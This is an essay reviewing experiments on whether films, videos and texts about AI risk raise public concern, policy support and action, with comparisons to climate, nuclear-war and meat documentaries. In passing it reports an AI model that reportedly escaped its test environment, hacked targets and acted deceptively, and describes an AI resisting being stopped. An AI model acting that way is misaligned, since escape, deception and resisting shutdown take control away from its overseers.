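Films can include far more detail than a list of arguments. Clearer Thinking, which publishes tools and research on reasoning, tested whether detail makes people more concerned. In October 2025, it asked 403 Americans about 16 possible problems with AI, from low-quality content to superintelligence (Travis M., *Study Report*). Half of them, chosen at random, read only a one-sentence definition of each problem, while the other half read the same sentence followed by a longer description with examples.

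Average concern was 0.14 points higher with the longer descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 4, but the difference was not statistically significant. This result is too uncertain to support Travis M.'s conclusion that the extra information made no difference. If people's average scores typically differed by about 0.9 points, which is plausible for a scale like this, the margin of error would be about 0.17 points either way. The true effect could then be anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 0.3 points, which includes the effect Hoes and Gilardi found on a scale of the same length.

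The comparison group also read a short warning, a one-sentence definition of superintelligence as an AI that "gains the power to shape civilization, potentially in ways harmful to humanity". The longer version imagined a billion AIs working together, explained why an AI told to make money would resist being stopped, and finished by saying that all life on earth could end. The study therefore measured how much the extra paragraphs added to a short warning, averaged over 16 problems, few of them catastrophic. It didn't measure the effect of warning people about AI catastrophe compared with giving them no warning.

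Travis M. offers three explanations for the small difference: people already had stable views, they were already too concerned to become more so, or their concern depends on values as much as facts. The first is consistent with 74% of participants saying they had at least moderate knowledge of AI. The second is less convincing, because the median level of concern was 2.63 out of 4, which left plenty of room to rise. Everyone also reported their general concern at the beginning and end of the survey, but the published account doesn't include the change, which would have allowed a direct comparison of before-and-after and randomised results in the same people.

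A longer text had a much larger effect in a 2025 experiment in the journal *Science Communication*, though it covered everyday harms rather than catastrophe. In May 2024, 877 Americans read a 405-word mock news article about AI's risks to jobs, health care, public safety and education, 829 read a similar article about its benefits, and 1,330 read only a one-sentence definition of AI. Everyone then rated AI's likely effect on those four areas and on people's quality of life, from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). The article about risks lowered the average rating by 0.80 points, and the article about benefits raised it by 0.40. The article about risks also slightly reduced trust in science.

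This experiment has a flaw that may have inflated both effects. The survey removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the comparison group had no article to skip. The researchers were therefore comparing patient readers with a mix of patient and impatient people, which partly undoes the random assignment. Comparing the two groups that read articles is safer, because the survey screened both the same way. Their averages differed by 1.2 points, so the articles clearly changed people's answers. But the questions covered the same topics as the articles, so participants could easily repeat what they had just read.

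Very short messages have much less effect. In an earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, some participants read a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of these, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who read no such sentence. The experiment also showed some people pictures of menacing AIs from films, which made no difference to their opinions. This result doesn't support the idea that frightening images are persuasive in themselves, though seeing a still picture is very different from watching a two-hour film.

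Telling people that the danger is close may not help much either. ScienceBlog reported that Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024 and told some of them that AI able to threaten their jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people who read the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than those who read the later ones. Losing a job is a more familiar worry than extinction, so people may have firmer opinions about it.

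### Comparing the sizes of the effects

The scales differ, so the table also shows each change as a share of its scale's full range.

| Study | Message | What people rated | Comparison | Change | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2022 | News videos and articles | Chance of extinction | None | +6.8 points | 7% |
| Kestin and Soares | Talk and conversation | Chance of catastrophe | None | +6.4 points | 6% |
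| AI Impacts | Short arguments | Chance of catastrophe | Not subtracted | +1.3 points | 1% |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines | AI's capability to cause catastrophe, 1–5 | No headlines | +0.25 to +0.28 | 6–7% |
| Travis M. | Longer descriptions | Concern about 16 problems, 0–4 | Short definitions | +0.14 | 4% |
| *Science Communication* experiment | Article on everyday risks | AI's effects on daily life, 1–7 | Definition of AI | −0.80 | 13% |

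Hoes and Gilardi's effect looks about as large as the rises in the two studies without a comparison group. The match is probably a coincidence, so it is weak evidence that those rises were almost entirely real. The same change in belief can look much larger on a five-point scale than in an estimate of probability. A person whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe goes from 1% to 3% could also move up one step on a five-point scale. Her answer would then rise by 2 percentage points on one measure and by a quarter of the scale on the other.

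The Observatory and AI Impacts asked the most similar questions but got very different results. Both asked Americans for a percentage before and after a short message, and the Observatory's average rose about five times as much. Neither figure subtracts the change in a control group, so control groups can't explain the gap. The Observatory's participants started at 13.5%, compared with 24% for AI Impacts, and answered when the idea was newer. They also saw real news items, while AI Impacts' participants read bare arguments. The Observatory asked about extinction in the next century, while AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment and told people to assume that very advanced AI gets built.

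Surveys find the most change when they ask people whether they have changed. After reading Wilson's text about the child heir, 52% of readers said they had become moderately or much more concerned. In the AI Impacts poll, which compared people's answers before and after reading, only 20% gave a higher estimate afterward. The two surveys differed in other ways, including that Wilson asked about concern rather than probability, but people's poor memory of their earlier attitudes could easily explain much of the gap.

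A single trial could remove most of these differences by asking everyone the same question and varying only what they see beforehand. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of whether conversations with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, used a design that would suit a film. Some participants discussed their conspiracy belief with the AI, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic, such as cats versus dogs. In another of the study's experiments, the researchers told some people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. Most people who buy a ticket for a film about AI risk know that it may be intended to change their minds, so participants would be more like a real audience if they were told the film's purpose.

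## Does greater concern become support for policy?

To some extent it does. People who have just read a warning about AI are more likely to say that the government should act, but they aren't reliably more likely to support particular laws. Most people who say they will sign a petition never do. All the experiments in this section used text, and the largest was about jobs, not catastrophe.

### Fearful and hopeful articles

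Johanna Roniger tested whether the emotional tone of a warning affects what people want done about AI. For her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, she randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles said that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

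The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of the fearful article's readers rated the existential risk from AI a 7, compared with 2% of the control group. If the four groups were the same size, that is about 27 people compared with 6. Its readers were also a third as likely as the control group to choose 1. Participants' estimates of the chance of such a catastrophe within five and ten years followed the same pattern. Roniger's experiment therefore helps fill a gap left by Hoes and Gilardi, whose clearest result was that warnings make AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe.

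All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Readers of the hopeful article were the most supportive, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Roniger also asked people whether they intended to look for more information or start a conversation about the risks in the next six months. These intentions rose slightly among readers of the fearful and hopeful articles. She doesn't report a significant rise for the mixed article, which is odd if either fear or hope is enough to raise them.

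Roniger's explanation is that the two policies depend on different beliefs. People who felt more fear were more supportive of both, but support for regulation seemed to depend even more on whether people expected it to work. This makes sense, because someone who hears that AI could kill everyone has a reason to want it stopped. To support a new agency, she also has to believe that its officials will understand the technology and that companies will obey them. People who felt more hope were less supportive of a pause. Hearing about promising safety work could make someone more confident in the agency and less convinced that a pause is necessary.

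The experiment only partly tests this explanation. Roniger randomly assigned which article people read, but she couldn't randomly assign their feelings or their beliefs about regulation. Someone who already distrusted AI might feel more fear while reading, but would have supported a pause anyway. She also wrote just one article for each tone, and readers found the fearful one less credible, so tone wasn't the only difference. She acknowledges that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A cleaner test would give everyone the same warning and vary only whether it ended with an example of regulation that had worked.

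### A politician's warning about jobs

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) examines a more familiar danger with a much larger sample. In October and November 2024, the researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a pessimistic, optimistic or balanced three-paragraph statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, and a control group read none. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The balanced one combined the two.

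Everyone then answered a yes-or-no question about whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and gave reasons. Next, they could sign one of three petitions, each matching one of the statements. The table gives the treatment effects in percentage points, and an asterisk marks those that are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Optimistic statement | Balanced statement | Pessimistic statement |
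|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6* | +4.0* | +6.7* |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9* | +5.5* | +12.1* |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0* | −3.5* | +0.8 |
| Willing to sign the pessimistic petition | −2.3* | −1.4 | +0.9 |
| Willing to sign the optimistic petition | −1.3 | −3.4* | −0.9 |

The pessimistic statement raised support for intervention by politicians from 64% in the control group to about 71%. The effect was 10.8 percentage points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany, where it wasn't statistically significant. The statement probably had a larger effect in Italy than in Germany, since a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if the true effects were equal. Battiston and colleagues, however, report no significant differences between countries.

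These results don't isolate the effect of concern, because the politician both described a danger and promised to act on it. Readers may have responded to the promise as much as to the danger. A film that ends by asking viewers to contact Congress also combines a warning with a proposed action.

Support for specific policies changed less clearly. Participants could select any number of nine policies, including a tax on robots, a universal income, stronger regulation of AI and social media, and training for workers. Every statement, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. In the United States, for example, support for constraining big technology companies rose by 3.0 points after the pessimistic statement and by 2.5 after the optimistic one. Reading about AI and jobs at all may have led people to select more policies. Support for robot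 taxes, however, was clearly higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

When 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey about two months later, their policy preferences no longer differed according to which statement they had read.

Each statement had most effect on the people who initially disagreed with it. Before showing anyone a statement, Battiston and colleagues asked people to describe in their own words how automation and AI were affecting jobs. They used an AI model to sort the answers, and classed 37% of people as pessimistic, 23% as balanced and 11% as optimistic. The rest didn't know. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists. The pessimistic statement made people more likely to mention job losses, but mainly those who had started out as optimists. As a result, the two sides became more alike. This is partly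 to be expected, because a pessimist who was going to mention job losses anyway can't become more likely to do so.

### From agreeing to signing

The pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention the most, but it did not significantly affect willingness to sign a petition, which was 45% in the control group. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces political mobilisation, but only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced it. Among people over 65, the pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign the matching petition by 7.7 points. That increase is too large to attribute to chance, even though the researchers checked many subgroups.

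Almost 43% of the whole sample said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% did. That is roughly 340 signatures from 4,900 people who said they would sign, or one in 14.

Some of this gap comes from the survey itself. The polling company didn't allow a link to the petition next to the question, so the link appeared on the final screen. Experiments with AI chatbots and real British petitions have avoided this delay. Participants also had to leave the survey and sign on Change.org, a public website. Still, clicking a link and signing a petition takes much less effort than most things campaigners ask for, such as phoning a member of Congress. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same rate across the US population would produce 6.8 million signatures, but most Americans will never get the link from a survey company.

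People's stated intentions overstated how many would sign and also failed to predict which petition would get the most signatures. In the control group, about 27% of those willing to sign chose the optimistic petition, but it received only 12% of the real signatures. About 36% chose the balanced petition, which received 52%. The statements people read shifted these choices by only a few points, so they can't explain the difference. People who preferred the optimistic petition were apparently less motivated to sign it.

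The researchers couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so the pessimistic statement may have produced more signatures without changing what people said they would do.

### Extinction or everyday harms?

Some people who want the public to act on AI risk think campaigners should talk less about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give three psychological reasons:

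- People avoid thinking about their own death, so they tend to dismiss a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies".
- People underestimate exponential growth, so the accelerating progress in AI 2027 feels unrealistic to them.
- People engage more easily with dangers they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

A parent can easily imagine a child becoming too attached to a chatbot, and a worker can imagine losing a job. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore recommend building campaigns around children and jobs. They hope these campaigns will pressure politicians to pass laws that also reduce catastrophic risk.

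The researchers' main evidence is an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans, for which they wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

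This is good evidence that Americans prefer messages about jobs and children to messages about extinction when they see them together. But it doesn't show that messages about extinction fail, because the method can only rank messages against each other. If one charity appeal persuades 20% of readers to donate and another persuades 15%, the second ranks lower, but sending it is still much better than sending nothing. The survey had no control group and didn't give anyone the chance to act.

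Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, people picked mental health messages as the most compelling about as often as the least compelling. Different messages about extinction might also have done better.

The survey didn't test the psychological explanations, and some of its results don't fit the first one. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also concern mass death, did better than messages about inequality. Much of the paper's case for talking about children rests on the public reaction to a teenager's suicide, which is also a reminder of death. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, changed public opinion, but they respond that its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima and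 that many people remembered the Second World War. If that explains the film's effect, the main obstacle for a film about AI would be that the danger is unfamiliar, not that it is deadly.

The paper's other argument is that after three years of prominent warnings, there was no mass movement and hardly anyone was searching online for "AI extinction". But nobody knows how much public interest there would have been without the warnings, and most causes never produce a mass movement.

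Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners as well as researchers. They take extinction risk seriously and say they want to mobilise the public, so they have no obvious motive to play down the danger. But two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which had identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in its own survey a few months earlier, so the team was testing a strategy it already favoured.

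A randomised trial by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, comes closer to measuring action. It is described in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a forum post by a technology entrepreneur who agrees with Trippenbach and colleagues. In the trial, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

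The top score is exactly 100, so the index probably measures each harm relative to the most effective one. If so, extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that only 14% of people were willing to act, or that reading about extinction had no effect. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the post doesn't break down the signatures by which harm people had read about, which would be much more informative than the index.

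The Lab designed its research for campaigners. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding appeal for experiments of this kind, describes a "mobilization gap" between the public's concern about AI and its participation in campaigns. The Lab promised to find at least three to five concerns and messages that increase people's willingness to act. That promise gave the Lab a reason to look for differences between messages, but no obvious reason to want extinction to come last.

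Besides citing surveys, the forum post compares two campaigns. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. The comparison is unfair because going to a protest takes far more effort than signing a petition. Stopping one local project is also more achievable than changing how the world develops AI.

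Worry about jobs doesn't always lead to action either. In the Seismic Foundation's focus groups, people cared deeply about AI taking jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter. This fits Battiston and colleagues' finding that warning people about jobs increased their demand for intervention but not their willingness to sign a petition.

Roniger's experiment is the best evidence on the other side, since all three of her articles about catastrophe increased support for regulation. Wilson's participants also reported becoming more supportive after reading about catastrophic risks, though the way he asked probably exaggerated the change. Roniger compared warnings about catastrophe with no warning, while Trippenbach and colleagues compared them with warnings about other harms. Both could be right, since a message about extinction may increase support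 for regulation, but by less than a message about children. An experiment with both messages and a control group could test this, ideally by measuring signatures as well as opinions.

### Making catastrophe plausible

Campaigners could also use everyday harms to introduce catastrophic ones. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 where conservative and liberal Americans used a dial to record their reactions to scripted messages. The script began with present problems, such as job losses and harm to children, then moved to catastrophe and then to regulation.

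In the first round, the script quoted warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to make catastrophe credible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked targets including the AI company Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they stopped dismissing future catastrophe as scaremongering.

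This supports the idea that people struggle with catastrophe because it is unfamiliar, and it suggests that a film could overcome this by using a real incident. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as adding an acknowledgement that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The groups were also small, and the firm's summary gives no figures, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

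The participants' doubts about government fit Roniger's finding that people support regulation more when they expect it to work. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and reacted better to specific measures than to "more regulation". Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators.

In the first round, participants backed all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included mandatory reporting of dangerous incidents and a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis. If larger surveys find the same, a film could increase support for such policies by explaining what they would do, even if it didn't make viewers more afraid of AI.

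## Does video persuade more than text, and does the effect last?

Video changes people's attitudes only slightly more than text with the same content. Both can still have an effect several days later, but the effect usually shrinks, and viewers often don't do what they said they would. None of this evidence comes from films about AI catastrophe. The best comparisons of video and text use short clips about politics and COVID-19, and the longest follow-ups come from films about other dangers.

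### The same message on screen and on paper

The Existential Risk Observatory's news videos raised people's estimates by 4.8 points more than its articles did, but the videos and articles also differed in their speakers and arguments. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by comparing each video with its own transcript.

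Two randomised experiments with a total of 7,609 Americans compared video with text. One used 48 political advertisements on topics such as climate change and the minimum wage, and the other used 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each of three or four messages, participants were randomly assigned to watch the video, read a transcript that also described the important visuals, or receive no information. They then rated how far they agreed with the message's main claim. Those who saw the video or transcript also rated whether the events in it had really happened and how likely they were to share it with a friend or colleague.

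The table gives the difference between video and transcript in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. A person in the middle of a group who moves up by 0.1 standard deviations goes from being ahead of 50% of the group to 54%.

| What people rated | Political ads | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the events really happened | +0.26 | +0.28 |
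| Agreement with the main claim | +0.08 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of sharing the message | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Interest in learning more | +0.01 | +0.01 |

Video had a much bigger advantage on the question about events because that question asked only whether something had happened. After a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college, for example, participants rated whether he had actually said this. Footage is strong evidence that he did, whereas someone could have made up a transcript. But the footage is no better than the transcript as evidence that college should be free. Wittenberg and colleagues also suggest that people find video easier to take in, which makes it feel more believable.

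Similarly, a film of a famous researcher warning about extinction could convince viewers that the researcher is worried, but they would still have to decide whether the worry is justified. Video might be more persuasive when people doubt that an event happened, such as an AI model escaping from its test environment.

Video's advantage was small in absolute terms, but so was the effect of reading a transcript. Compared with no information, the transcripts raised agreement by 0.07 standard deviations for the political ads and 0.14 for the COVID-19 clips. Adding video's advantage gives total effects of about 0.15 and 0.25, so video was about twice as persuasive as a transcript. Video is therefore the better choice for a campaigner if it costs about the same and reaches as many people.

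Two features of the experiments make it hard to apply this ratio elsewhere. The text was a transcript, which is dull to read, and a well-written article on the same subject would probably have persuaded more people, shrinking video's advantage. Participants also had to sit through whatever they were assigned, and only 4,629 of the 8,381 people who entered the political ads experiment passed the checks that they could play and follow a video. People scrolling through social media can skip anything, so if they stop for videos more often than for articles, video could have a much larger total effect.

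There is some evidence that people stop more often for video. *Is the Medium Still the Message?* (Wittenberg, 2023), a doctoral dissertation, examined five years of political posts on Facebook and found that videos tended to attract more attention than news articles. But in an experiment for the same dissertation, people who could choose what to view and share had no consistent preference for video.

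*Let's Get Reel*, a 2026 preprint on foreign policy, also gives little reason to think that video is especially persuasive. The experiment compared an AI-generated video with a long text, a long text with images, and a short text. The video changed policy preferences about as much as the long text and slightly less than the text with images. All three changed preferences more than the short text. This suggests that the amount of detail mattered more than the format, although a professionally made video might have been more persuasive.

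### Days and months later

Short messages can still affect people's opinions a few days later. In an experiment in Wittenberg's dissertation, people answered questions immediately after a political message and again several days later. According to Zimmerman (2023), in *Analyzing pathways to persuasion*, over 2,000 Americans took part, and the effects of video and text both "eroded slightly over time", with almost no difference between them. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, likewise found that the effect of one short article or video clip from partisan media can last up to a week. They concluded that testing whether effects build up when people see several such items would take an unrealistic number of participants.

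*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 77 randomised comparisons testing stories on film, television and radio, most of them about health or prejudice. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, stories moved people's answers and behaviour by an average of 0.24 standard deviations in the intended direction. The average was 0.27 when researchers measured the outcome immediately and 0.20 when they waited more than a day, a difference that was not statistically significant.

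In almost all studies that measured both short-term and long-term effects, the effects declined, though a few still found an effect more than a year later. These studies are more informative than comparisons between studies with and without a delay, which could understate the fading if the studies with a delay used better stories or easier subjects.

The average effect was also larger in laboratories (0.32) than in field experiments (0.11), where people watched or listened in more natural conditions. The field average was too uncertain to rule out zero. If films about AI follow the same pattern, a trial with paid participants could greatly overstate a film's effect on people who watch it at home.

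In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested online video in more natural conditions. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. Some participants could also earn $20 every two weeks by answering quiz questions about the creators' non-political videos. These participants watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each creator.

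Shortly before the presidential election, their policy views were about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than those of people paid to follow non-political creators. The difference had shrunk by January, but they still gave more of their donations to liberal causes. They were no more likely to vote, protest or take part in politics in other ways.

Creators who rarely discussed politics changed people's policy views about as much as those who discussed it all the time, despite making far fewer political videos. Participants also rated the less political creators as more informative and trustworthy. So an AI campaigner might do well to persuade a popular cooking or science channel to cover AI risk occasionally. Chmel and colleagues also sent some people similar messages by text and email, which generally had less effect than the videos. But the quizzes paid people to watch the creators closely,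 so this isn't a clean test of format.

### Films about climate change

Nolan surveyed cinemagoers and students about *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary. In *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2010), Nolan reports that all three rose after the film. Nolan also asked people a month later what they had done. According to an article in The Conversation on the film's tenth anniversary, their greater willingness didn't necessarily translate into action.

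The best long-term study of a catastrophe film is about *The Age of Stupid*, a 92-minute film released in 2009. In the film, climate change has devastated the world by 2055, and an old man watches footage from 2008 and asks why people didn't save themselves. The rest is mostly documentary, including the stories of a man who lost his home in Hurricane Katrina and a mountain guide whose glacier is disappearing.

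Rachel Howell of the University of Edinburgh asked people in the foyer of a local cinema to fill in one questionnaire before the film and another straight after it. Of the 241 people who did both, 162 answered again 10 to 14 weeks later (Howell, 2011, *Lights, camera … action?*). She contacted them once more 15 months after the film and matched answers from 104 people (Howell, 2014, *Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications*). This was a before-and-after study, but it followed a real audience that had chosen to see a feature film about a global catastrophe.

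The table gives the percentage of those 104 people who agreed with each statement.

| Statement | Before | Straight after | 10–14 weeks | 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I feel motivated to try to do something about climate change | 94.0 | 95.1 | 92.3 | 90.4 |
| I can do something to prevent it getting worse | 89.2 | 94.1 | 88.4 | 86.5 |
| It's worth lobbying politicians about it | 89.1 | 88.3 | 83.7 | 79.9 |
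| I fear humanity will not do enough to prevent catastrophe | 85.2 | 87.1 | 89.5 | 88.4 |

Viewers' motivation and their sense of being able to help rose significantly right after the film. The rise in motivation is hard to see in the table because nearly everyone already agreed before the film, and the change was in how strongly they agreed. By the first follow-up, both measures had returned to about their starting levels, and they were still there a year later.

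Belief in lobbying politicians fell below its starting level, but probably not because of the film. Between the screenings and the first follow-up, the British press revealed that members of Parliament had been misusing their expenses, and Howell suspects that this scandal put people off politicians. A comparison group would have shown whether the film contributed to the drop. It could also have revealed a lasting benefit, since concern might have fallen further among people who never saw the film.

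Concern about climate change had little room to rise, because 82% of the original audience were already "very concerned", the highest option, before the film. Straight after it, the figure was 83%. But when Howell asked directly whether the film had made them more concerned, 83% said yes. Some may have become more worried without the scale recording it, but Graham and Coppock showed that people are also poor judges of how much their attitudes have changed.

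Howell found a clear case of this problem at the 15-month follow-up, when many people credited the film with habits, such as turning down the heating, that they had earlier attributed to other reasons. This also casts doubt on a more encouraging result from the first follow-up, when 28% said the film had led them to raise awareness among people they knew, or to do so more than before.

Holiday flights were a better test because Howell could compare people's stated plans with what they later reported doing. Of the people who stayed in the study, 20 had said at the first follow-up that they were planning holidays without flying that year because of the film. Nine of them flew anyway. Howell calculated that about 10 would have flown if their plans had made no difference. Twenty people are too few to rule out a modest effect, but people who had decided not to fly for other reasons were significantly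 more likely to have avoided flying. Their reasons may have been practical, such as a lack of money, and so lasted longer than any feeling from a film.

### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched ABC's television film about a nuclear attack on the United States (Overpeck, 2012, *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*). The evidence that the film changed public opinion is weaker than Trippenbach and colleagues suggest when they accept that it did.

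*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) describes national telephone surveys conducted before and after the film *The Day After* on the evening it was broadcast. Many people had expected the film to shift public attitudes significantly, but the surveys did not find a large shift.

The film also doesn't seem to have made Americans think nuclear war was more likely. In a University of Chicago master's thesis, Powell points out that their expectations of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and were already declining when the film aired a year later. National polls can't isolate the film's effect, since relations with the Soviet Union and other news also affected people's fears. But any lasting fear the film caused in its huge audience didn't reverse the decline.

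Opinion polls may have missed other effects. A film could easily make people think more about nuclear war without changing their minds about whether the country should build more missiles. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. They asked how much nuclear war was on people's minds and whether people thought their own political actions could help prevent it. Schofield and Pavelchak argue that reports of the polls gave the wrong impression of the film's impact.

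A comparison group is also hard to find for a film this popular. People who didn't watch it still heard about it from friends, newspapers and television, so it reached them too. Finding a comparison group will be easier for films about AI as long as most people haven't seen or heard of them.

### A documentary about farmed animals

*Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat* (Mathur et al., 2021) reports three randomised experiments with a 20-minute documentary that encourages people to eat less meat and other animal products for health, environmental and animal welfare reasons. The comparison groups watched an unrelated video.

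In one experiment, 300 people from Prolific answered questions straight after the video. Of those who saw the documentary, 68% said they intended to eat less meat and other animal products over the next week, compared with 20% of the comparison group. This is a very large difference, and judged by these answers alone, the film would have seemed very successful.

In another experiment, Mathur and colleagues waited about 12 days and asked 649 similar people what they had eaten in the past week. To discourage people from giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, they disguised the follow-up as an unrelated survey and included questions about other foods. On average, people who had seen the documentary reported eating only 9 grams (a third of an ounce) less than the comparison group. The true difference could plausibly be anything from about 170 grams less to 150 grams more.

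Attitudes were no different by then either. This makes it less likely that viewers were convinced but lacked willpower. Either the film's effect on their views had faded within two weeks, or many of those who stated good intentions right after the film were trying to please the researchers. The two experiments used different people, so they can't show what happened to any one person's intentions.

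A separate analysis found weak evidence that the film worked on people who paid attention. About three-quarters of its viewers correctly identified its subject and picked no wrong answers, and these people may have eaten about 9 ounces less a week as a result. But the analysis assumes that the film had no effect on anyone who failed the check, and the result was only just statistically significant.

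Howell (2014) suggested that filmmakers could use viewers' concern by asking them to make pledges and set goals right after a screening. Mathur and colleagues tried this in their remaining experiment, with 665 people who had taken part in nutrition research or asked about doing so. After the documentary, viewers could pledge to cut down on particular foods, choose a date and pick strategies, such as eating only plants on Mondays. A week later, the researchers emailed them a reminder of their plan. After two weeks, viewers reported eating 2.5 ounces less than the comparison group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Only a third of participants completed the follow-up, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

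Other videos about farmed animals haven't clearly done better. Faunalytics' *Can Informative Videos Reduce Meat Consumption?* calls the experimental evidence for many of them "underwhelming". But films can sometimes change what people do. Across the experiments Rahmani and colleagues combined, stories changed behaviour by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, slightly less than they changed attitudes.

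### How far this applies to AI

Most of the AI studies described so far measured effects immediately. Battiston and colleagues' experiment provides the clearest delayed result: the politician's statements no longer affected policy preferences two months later. Those statements were short texts about jobs, so the result is weak evidence about how long a film about extinction would affect viewers.

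A feature film might have a more lasting effect. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, combined earlier studies of environmental messages and found that longer messages changed behaviour more, and that stories raised perceived risk more when people saw them on video. However, the longer messages may have differed from the shorter ones in quality or subject. *The Age of Stupid* was an hour and a half long, but its audience's increase in motivation was gone within 14 weeks.

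AI catastrophe is less familiar than climate change was to Howell's audience or nuclear war was to Americans in 1983. Films about AI may therefore have more room to change people's minds, and at the Harvard talk, newcomers to the subject shifted much more than experts did. In discussing her results, Howell similarly suggests that a climate film might have a clearer long-term effect on people who weren't already engaged. But a new opinion may also be easier to lose. A viewer who has never thought about AI risk could leave the cinema alarmed, hear nothing more about it for a month and stop thinking about it. If AI stays in the news, though, each new story could remind her of the film.

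Political division is harder to compare. In a poll that Sightline cites, the share of Democrats who were very concerned about global warming had risen from 76% in 1999 to 85%, while the share of Republicans had fallen from 59% to 46%. The split began well before *An Inconvenient Truth*, but having a former Democratic vice president as its star is unlikely to have helped the film persuade Republicans. AI may be less divisive so far, since the conservatives and liberals in Engagious's groups backed the same six policies. This could change if one party takes up the issue, but films might still persuade some opponents. Chmel and colleagues found signs that progressive creators had larger effects on viewers who didn't already agree with them.

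The biggest difference may be in what viewers can do. People who want to eat less meat have to resist a habit several times a day, but they can start at the next meal without anyone's help. Someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe has few obvious things to do at home. The action suggested in *The AI Doc*, contacting Congress, takes a few minutes and doesn't require a new habit, so it matters less if viewers' motivation fades within weeks. They still have to act before it fades, though, and few of Battiston and colleagues' participants signed the petitions they had said they would sign. A cinema could show a QR code that opens a message to each viewer's representative, and count how many people send it before they leave.

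Researchers could find out whether the change in beliefs lasts by copying Mathur and colleagues' disguised follow-up. A month after a randomised trial of *The AI Doc*, they could invite the participants to an apparently unrelated survey with a few questions about AI among many others.

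## Does a viewer's initial position predict whether they recommend or share?

Nobody appears to have measured both what viewers believed before watching a film or video about AI catastrophic risk and whether they then recommended or shared it. The idea that initial position is only weakly linked to recommending or sharing therefore rests on indirect evidence. The best of that evidence comes from conversations with AI chatbots about other political causes, and it suggests that people's initial position can matter for whether they act.

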